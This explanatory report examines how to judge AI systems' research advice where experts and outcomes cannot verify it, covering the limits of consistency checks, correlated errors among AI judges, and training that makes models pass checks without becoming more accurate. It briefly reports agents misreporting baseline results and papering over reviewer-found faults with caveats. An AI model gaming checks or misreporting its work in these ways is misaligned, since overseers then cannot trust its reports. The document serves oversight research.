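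*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) uses public review scores to estimate how often two committees would disagree at ICLR, another large AI conference. It estimates that they would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers for 2017 to 2025, with no reliable trend. The method may understate disagreement. When checked against the 2021 experiment, it gave 21.9%, while the actual figure was 26.6% among papers that authors had not withdrawn.

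### Research ideas before and after the work

One way to test an AI system's research judgement is to compare it with experts' judgement. Anthropic has published TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for safety research. Experienced researchers judged which proposals were better, and the benchmark's designers looked for cases where people agree. The designers estimate that researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. But a system with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it was right and they were wrong.

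To find out whether such ratings predict anything, someone has to carry out the ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did this with ideas from an earlier study, in which experts had rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea, 19 from people and 24 from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent about 100 hours each on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. The average scores, out of 10, were as follows:

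| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. Afterwards they could see whether it did, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that nobody had raised earlier.

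The ratings from before the work did little to predict which ideas would do well. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. These figures are imprecise. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of −0.09 is compatible with a true one from about −0.5 to 0.3. Experts may have some ability to pick good ideas, but the study found no sign of it.

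The final scores are still opinions, though better informed ones. All the ideas were about prompting language models, which takes few resources to test, and the AI system is now old. The study also could not assess ideas that neither the people nor the system had proposed.

### TasteVal: choosing experiments for a measurable result

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) replaces reviewers with numerical scores on hidden test data. The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under evaluation decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. A second AI agent, the same in every run, writes all the code, so differences in coding skill do not affect the comparison. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor.

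Jaffe and Sherburn also hired 24 experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent and the same computing budget. They compare each model with the best expert attempt on each task by taking the lower of the two final scores and measuring how soon the higher-scoring attempt reached it. If a model needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in the full 40, its *compute multiplier* is 40/20 = 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost.

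This kind of reference still works when the system is better than every expert, because both can be ranked on the test data. A good average can still hide a blind spot, because a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. Jaffe and Sherburn read transcripts and found a weakness in how models judge whether a result is significant. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result.

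The benchmark also offers limited evidence about missed options. Its designers chose tasks on which the best achievable score lies far beyond what experts reach, so every attempt left room for improvement. Nobody knows which experiments would have closed the gap, or whether anyone could have found them in 40 hours. An AI labeller classified 540 of the models' submissions and all of the experts', and found no component that was new to the literature. If an original approach would have done much better, both groups missed it.

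TasteVal does not measure the choice of problem, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of research taste. Real projects also seldom come with a ready-made score. On four tasks, the researchers hid the scoring method from the models, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison disadvantaged the model because the experts had known how their work would be scored.

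### Checkable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Part of their evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a 2026 study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan. The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, computing power and $3,000 to spend on the model. The people who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

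The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which had a multiplier of 0.84 in TasteVal, statistically indistinguishable from the best experts. So it planned experiments towards a known score about as well as experts, but was far worse than them at deciding what would answer a question. The comparison is rough, because the model had different tools in the two studies and the second covered only two papers. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. But some faults were plain, such as conclusions drawn from small, hand-made datasets, and nearly all of the faults recurred when one project was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol.

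METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new evaluations. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These open-ended tests can show that a system is worse than its graders, but they would be much less reliable if the system were better than its graders. The researchers who reviewed the agents' papers could name better options because they had spent months working on the same questions. They might also reject an agent's approach that was better than theirs but unfamiliar.

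Blind spots are also more likely to survive in domains without an automatic check, because training and people are both less able to catch a system's mistakes there.

### Why a blind spot could stay hidden

Suppose an AI system chooses a laboratory's research projects and systematically underrates one kind of approach. The experts who review its choices may underrate that approach too, since they have read much of what the system learned from. Their standing as experts does not rule this out, because in fields without a measure of performance, people usually identify experts by asking other experts. AI reviewers may also miss the problem. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI reviews of papers focused on technical validity and gave less attention to novelty than expert reviewers did. Such a reviewer might correct the plan's statistics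 without questioning why it leaves out a whole approach.

People can deliberately challenge shared assumptions. In Klein's *premortem*, team members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and take two minutes to write down why. This brings out doubts they had kept to themselves, but it helps less with assumptions that nobody on the team has ever doubted. To challenge those, the laboratory would need critics from outside the field.

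Even if a critic suspects that the neglected approach is better, there are no results to compare because the laboratory never tried it. A half-hearted trial can be worse than none, as it was with the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied. The agents proposed ideas close to those in papers written by humans, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Without the human papers, a reader would have seen only a report that the ideas had failed.

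However, trying alternatives is getting cheaper. Si and colleagues paid their researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or roughly $2,700 per project. An average TasteVal run with Opus 5.5 cost $282. A laboratory could spend a tenth of its budget on randomly chosen approaches that its AI system ranks low, and compare the results with those from the approaches it ranks highest. This would work for small experiments. But a company can't both merge and stay independent to compare the outcomes, and some research programmes need a decade and a large team before anyone can tell whether they work.

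A plan's failure may reveal little about why it failed. Suppose that 30% of well-chosen research programmes in a difficult field succeed, and that a blind spot cuts this to 15%. A programme then has a 70% chance of failing without the blind spot and an 85% chance with it, so one failure multiplies the odds that the blind spot exists by only 0.85/0.70, or about 1.2. Ten independent failures would multiply them by about seven. Researchers would need about 120 programmes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a direct comparison. In the meantime, the system's defenders could blame bad luck, poor execution or too little money, perhaps correctly.

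A team can often isolate the cause of a failure by changing one thing at a time, as Martin and colleagues did when they reordered Stockfish's list of moves. This works well for a training run that the team can repeat overnight, but not for a five-year programme or a national policy.

### Why it might come to light

Anyone who thinks blind spots would stay hidden has to explain how they could do serious harm unnoticed. A blind spot matters only if it makes results worse, and people care about results. If the council's charge increases traffic, drivers will complain, and if a research method does not work, anyone who tries it will be disappointed.

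This argument is convincing for plans that fail to achieve their goals. It does not cover missed options, because a laboratory that publishes steadily has no obvious reason to suspect it could have made twice the progress. Results can also mislead, as they did for the physician with unwashed hands.

Rivals provide the comparison that a single organisation lacks. Kahneman and Klein cite Michael Lewis's account of baseball scouts, who gave too much weight to a player's appearance despite years of experience. A club that noticed could sign better players for less and win more games. Cities can likewise learn from others that chose differently, and later researchers have a strong incentive to overturn famous results. But rivals expose a mistake only if some of them don't make it. If every club or city took its advice from the same AI system, they might all neglect the same option, and no comparison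 would reveal it.

Critics can also check the work part by part. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, grades each submission on many separate requirements. Nine agents made 135 submissions. Fifteen misreported the results of the methods used for comparison, and 128 lacked adequate records, such as a plan written before the evaluation. Only three agents had any submissions that met every requirement for research integrity, and GPT-6 Astra had the most, with 11 out of 15. A reader who judged each paper only as a whole could easily have missed such faults.

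AI reviewers can help with this kind of checking. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study repeatedly sent their drafts for AI review, and the reviews identified many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and left the faults in place. But checking individual experiments does not establish whether a research programme is worthwhile, because every experiment can be honest and correct while the programme pursues the wrong question.

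The KataGo defeats give some reason for hope, since even amateurs can understand the program's mistake once someone shows it to them. Kahneman and Klein describe how other chess grandmasters could not find certain ideas of Bobby Fischer or Garry Kasparov but saw that they were right when led through them. Similarly, few people can quickly think of a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but everyone accepts "sky" once they hear it. If better research plans are like this, people can recognise an AI system's mistakes without being as good as the system, as long as someone, or another AI system, points them out.

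Finding the mistake and confirming it were both easier in Go, however. The adversary could learn to exploit KataGo's weakness because the rules determined who had won each game. A program searching for weaknesses in research strategy would have no such signal. In Go, people could also confirm the mistake by seeing the stones captured. An argument for a different research strategy offers only a prediction, which experts may find persuasive even if it is wrong, as the ratings in Si and colleagues' study suggest.

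### Until someone looks, for years, or for good

"Hidden" can mean that the evidence exists but nobody has examined it. Epic, a health software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute). Anyone who compared its warnings with patients' records could find this out. Misreported results and conclusions drawn from tiny datasets can be hidden in the same way. Finding such errors mainly takes access, money and the willingness to check, and AI reviewers may make checking much cheaper.

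Other errors stay hidden for years because the evidence does not exist yet. To get it, someone may have to carry out a neglected research programme, invent a new method or wait for a policy's effects. Chess authorities misjudged the ending with two bishops against a knight for more than a century, until a computer could work through every position. An AI system better than all experts could shorten such a delay by discovering the option people overlooked. It could also lengthen the delay if it has a blind spot for that option and people have stopped looking because they rely on the system.

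Some errors leave no evidence that anyone could ever collect, as when a government wrongly rejects a treaty on an AI system's advice. Other countries' treaties offer some guidance, but their results may have depended on circumstances that will not recur. Kahneman and Klein illustrate how much chance affects history by asking what the 20th century would have been like if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female. The effect of a somewhat better or worse treaty could be undetectable among influences that large.

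How people carry out a decision can determine whether its errors stay hidden for good. If the council introduces its charge everywhere on the same day, it may never learn what the streets would have been like without the charge. It could instead start in half of the suitable districts, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest after a year. Drivers who avoid the charge by using other districts would make the comparison less accurate, and the council would still learn nothing about a better scheme that neither it nor its adviser had considered.

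## How much a passed consistency check should reassure

When neither experts nor outcomes can show whether an AI system's advice is right, people can still check it for contradictions. A contradiction proves that there is an error. If the check finds no contradiction, the estimated chance of an error should fall, but not to zero. How far it should fall depends on how likely the check is to catch an error.

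### A pass in Bayes' rule

Let e be the share of a system's answers that are wrong, and s the sensitivity of a check without false alarms. Every right answer passes, and so does every wrong answer that the check misses. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer is wrong after it has passed is

e(1 − s) / [e(1 − s) + 1 − e].

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. A check with a sensitivity of 60% catches 60 of the wrong ones. Of the 940 answers that pass, 40 are wrong, or about 4%. If the check catches only 5 wrong answers, 95 of the 995 that pass are wrong, or about 9.5%, which is close to the 10% error rate without a check.

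| Sensitivity | Chance of error after a pass, if 10% of answers are wrong | If 30% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 28.9% |
| 25% | 7.7% | 24.3% |
| 60% | 4.3% | 14.6% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

A pass is weaker evidence that an answer is right if the check also fails some right answers. If s is the share of wrong answers that fail and a is the share of right answers that fail, a pass multiplies the odds of an error by (1 − s)/(1 − a). In Cho and colleagues' tests of language models, s was about 27% and a about 17%, so a pass lowered the chance of error only from 37% to 34%.

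Running more checks helps if they miss different errors. Passing five independent checks, each with a sensitivity of 60%, would lower a 10% chance of error to 0.1%. But if every check misses the same quarter of the errors, and each independently catches 80% of the rest, the chance of error after five passes is 2.7%, even though each check still has a sensitivity of 60%. A hundred more passes would barely change it.

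In games, a tester can measure a check's sensitivity with a tablebase. In an open-ended domain, the tester sees only the share of answers that fail, which is the error rate times the sensitivity (e · s) if there are no false alarms. An adviser that fails 1% of its checks could be wrong 2% of the time, if the check catches half of its errors, or 50% of the time, if the check catches one error in fifty. An answer that passes has a 1% chance of being wrong in the first case and a 49% chance in the second, and the tester can't tell from the results which case applies. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that finding no violations does not mean there are no errors.

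### Consistent features that have nothing to do with truth

A check can have low sensitivity because many things other than the truth are consistent. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed this for contrast-consistent search, a method meant to find out what a language model knows without using correct answers. The method searches for a *probe*, a small formula that takes the model's internal activations and returns the probability that a statement is true.

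For each question, the method prepares two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probe's outputs for them. The method chooses the probe that minimises the sum over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second penalises a probe that answers 50% to everything.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe based on any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve a perfect score of zero. For example, let h be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the others, and take a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the score are zero, even though the outputs depend only on the number of letters in the question.

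The proof shows that such probes exist but doesn't show that the method would find one, so the researchers tested this with the language model Chinchilla. They gave it film reviews to classify as positive or negative, with the word "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each. With these words added, the probes classified the reviews no better than chance. Of 50 probes that differed only in their random starting values, many instead identified the added word every time.

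In a more realistic version, each text included the opinion of Alice, a character described as an expert. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the tone of the review. An AI adviser on research strategy could fail in a similar way by reporting the prevailing opinion in a field instead of its own best estimate. Prevailing opinion is usually coherent, so the adviser would pass most consistency checks even where the field is wrong.

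### Errors that repeat

The simplest consistency check is to ask the same question several times. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works on science and trivia questions with known answers. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further attempts all gave an answer with the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Repeated questioning therefore catches a smaller share of a larger model's errors, just as Cho and colleagues' paraphrasing check caught a smaller share of GPT-4's.

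Tan and colleagues scored several error detectors by how often they rated a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, where guessing scores 50%. A detector that looks for variation between answers scored 82% to 92% on errors that varied. It scored only 36% to 54% on self-consistent errors, but poor performance there is almost guaranteed because those errors show no variation to detect. The results for other methods are more informative, because they also did worse on self-consistent errors. Probes trained on correct answers averaged 91% on errors that varied and 81% on self-consistent ones.

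### Models that make the same mistakes

Asking a second model might catch errors that the first one repeats, but only if the two models make different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 130 language models to multiple-choice questions. It measured how much more two models agreed than independent models of the same accuracy would, counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement. On this measure, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

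Such similarity distorts grading. When a large Qwen model graded free-text answers without seeing the solutions, it marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice versions, the Llama model scored higher, with 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Goel and colleagues note that they established correlations rather than causes, and only for multiple-choice tests.

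Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two of 71 models were both wrong about a question with four options, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing randomly among the wrong answers would give 33%. Some of the excess may come from tempting wrong options, which would attract even models that had nothing in common. The cause makes little difference to a user who relies on agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

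Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. These figures imply that when a second judge agrees with the first, the chance that the first is wrong falls from 8% to about 5%. If their errors were independent, it would fall below 1%.

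Models' forecasts appear to be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from an earlier study, so the comparison is rough.

There is also evidence that a second model can help catch errors that the first makes consistently. In Tan and colleagues' tests, when one model made a self-consistent error, a model from another company consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. These were open questions, which allow many more wrong answers than a multiple-choice test. The error detector worked better when it also used the second model's activations. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that agreement between independently trained models can identify right answers better than a model trained to grade reasoning, but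 only if the models' errors are largely uncorrelated.

Combining strong and weak models can make their errors less correlated. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. But weak models also make more mistakes. When eleven strong and weak models voted as judges, they were right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

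### Labels from coherence alone

The best evidence for trusting coherence comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They trained language models on labels that the models had produced themselves, with no correct answers, and often did as well as with correct labels. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, gives a set of true-or-false labels the score

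α · (sum over all examples of log P(label | example, all other labels)) − (number of contradictions).

P is the probability that the model assigns to a label given the other labelled examples, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when the labels all seem to follow one concept. On its own, it would reward labelling every statement true, because that makes each label easy to predict. The second part prevents this by penalising contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same sum as true.

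The method starts by labeling about eight examples at random. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the new labels if the score improves, and occasionally even if it doesn't, to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum.

Models trained on the resulting labels matched models trained on correct ones at judging solutions to maths problems and spotting common misconceptions. They beat models trained on paid annotators' labels at rating how helpful and harmless answers are. In another test, the model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. It was right 80% of the time, the same as with correct labels. Five human annotators were right only 60% of the time, even though they never contradicted themselves.

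In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose that the information comes from the model's original training, and that the search for coherence selects the labels that best fit what the model has already learned. In their theory, this works when the original training approximates the true answers well. The results of *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fit this account. The method performed nearly as well as human-labelled examples in several families of models, but made one small model worse on three of four datasets.

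Wen and colleagues built a task that the method could not solve. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to infer this definition, and it did no better than guessing. A more worrying case is a model that has learned the right concept but in which another concept is more prominent.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this on political statements, using simpler methods related to Wen and colleagues'. When they asked whether statements were factually correct, almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. They also mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, and the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the maths. Questions of strategy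 and policy often present both difficulties.

The original results may also look better than they are. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues came close to them with much simpler methods in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, which suggests that the tasks were easy. They also point out that the contradiction rule for the misconceptions task used the correct answers. It allowed two responses to share a label only if their true labels were the same, so the label of one obvious response could determine the labels of all the others.

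When other researchers ran Wen and colleagues' code on the task of rating answers, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Someone with correct labels could have stopped at the peak, but the method is meant for cases where nobody has them.

### Training on the check

Developers who know about a check may train a system to pass it. Fluri and colleagues used prompts as a simple substitute for such training. They told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each forecasting question and then answer both together. The share of question pairs whose probabilities were far from adding up to 100% fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. The share of violations rose on the checks that the prompt did not target, from 12.5% to 17.3% for rewording and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule. Each increase was only five violations, so both could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the improvement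 spread to these checks. Someone who saw only the 2.9% would have thought GPT-4's forecasts were much more coherent than they were.

Some developers train models to be consistent by having them answer each question several times and rewarding the answers that agree with the majority. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

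Such training can improve a model while ruining the check. For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions. On each of 80 questions, it gives the right answer 70% of the time, and its wrong answers are all different. On each of the other 20, it repeats one wrong answer 70% of the time and gives the right answer 30% of the time. A tester asks each question twice and passes the answers that match.

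| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are wrong | 38% | 20% |
| Share of wrong answers that the check catches | 74% | 0% |
| Chance of error after a pass | 19% | 20% |

Training removes the scattered errors and makes the repeated ones permanent. The model becomes more accurate, but every answer now passes the consistency check, so passing no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

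Training can also raise consistency without improving accuracy. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compares two rewards on competition maths problems, one for matching the majority of the model's own answers and one for being correct. Agreement between the model's answers rose much faster with the majority reward, but its accuracy did not benefit. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that learned to answer 0 to unrelated science questions, which earned it the full reward because its answers always agreed. In one case it had correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sugar and still gave 0 as its final answer.

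Such a collapse is not inevitable. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that training on majority votes can improve a model at first and only later make it collapse. According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a bonus for rare answers can keep a model from settling on its initial majority, depending on where in the calculation the developer adds it. But more varied answers are not necessarily more accurate. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) explains that training on majority votes can work nearly as well as training on verified answers, because errors in the votes tend to cancel over many questions if they have no common component. It also says that researchers have not settled when training without correct answers works.

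A tester can respond by keeping some checks out of training. Passing one of these checks is better evidence, but only if it would catch the errors that remain. A system that has learned to repeat its mistakes under one kind of rewording may repeat them under others.

### Carrying a measured sensitivity to another domain

One proposal is to measure a check's sensitivity where the answers are known, as in chess endings or mathematics, and to assume the same figure where they are not. This requires the errors in the two domains to be alike. If errors come in several kinds, the sensitivity is

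s = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …,

where w₁ is the share of errors of the first kind and s₁ is the share of those that the check catches. Suppose a check catches 80% of scattered errors and 5% of repeated ones. In mathematics, where 70% of a system's errors are scattered, its sensitivity is 57.5%. In research strategy, if only 20% are scattered, it is 20%.

Repeated mistakes are more likely to survive training where developers can't verify answers, so they probably make up a larger share of errors in strategy than in mathematics. Because a consistency check is less likely to catch repeated mistakes, its sensitivity measured in mathematics will probably overstate its sensitivity in strategy.

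The check must also work the same way in both domains. Rewording an equation seldom changes its meaning, but rewording a policy question may, which would add false alarms. Developers must not have trained the system on the check in only one domain. Finally, the tester needs to know how often the system is wrong in the new domain, which is usually unknown.

Hossain and colleagues' figures show how much this last condition matters. They tested the same three leading models as judges on a second benchmark, about the safety of responses. The correlation between the models' errors hardly changed, rising from 0.56 to 0.60, but their average accuracy fell from 92% to 71%. Someone relying on the first benchmark would have expected a 5% chance of error whenever two judges agreed. The same calculation for the second benchmark gives about 25%. The second judge's sensitivity as a check on the first also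 fell, from 40% to 28%, but this explains only a small part of the gap. With the sensitivity and false alarm rate from the first benchmark and the true error rate from the second benchmark, the chance of error would still have been about 20%.

Error detectors also perform somewhat worse on kinds of questions they weren't trained on. Tan and colleagues trained probes on science questions and tested them on trivia, and vice versa. The average score was lower than for probes trained and tested on the same kind of question, falling from 91% to 89% on errors that varied between attempts and from 81% to 75% on self-consistent errors, which consistency checks miss.

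Canavan and colleagues tested transfer between less similar tasks. They trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. On the same kind of score, it reached 87% with a large model and 67% with a smaller one from the same family. They warn that where nobody has correct answers to test against, such a method may fail unnoticed until the failure is catastrophic.

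A few trusted answers from the new domain would help. Hossain and colleagues developed a program that chooses how to combine the judges' votes. Given 100 human-labelled examples from each of eight new datasets, it chose a plain majority vote every time. But 100 examples are too few to measure sensitivity well. If 10 of the 100 answers are wrong and the check catches 6 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 26% to 88%. The chance of error after a pass could then range from 1.3% to 7.6%.

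None of these studies compares a consistency check's sensitivity in one domain with its sensitivity in another. Researchers could measure a check's sensitivity on chess endings and maths problems, use the results to predict its sensitivity on forecasting questions, and then test that prediction using questions whose outcomes are known. Repeating this for many pairs of domains would show how far off such predictions usually are. But every domain in the test would have answers that someone can verify, and the predictions might be less accurate in domains without them.
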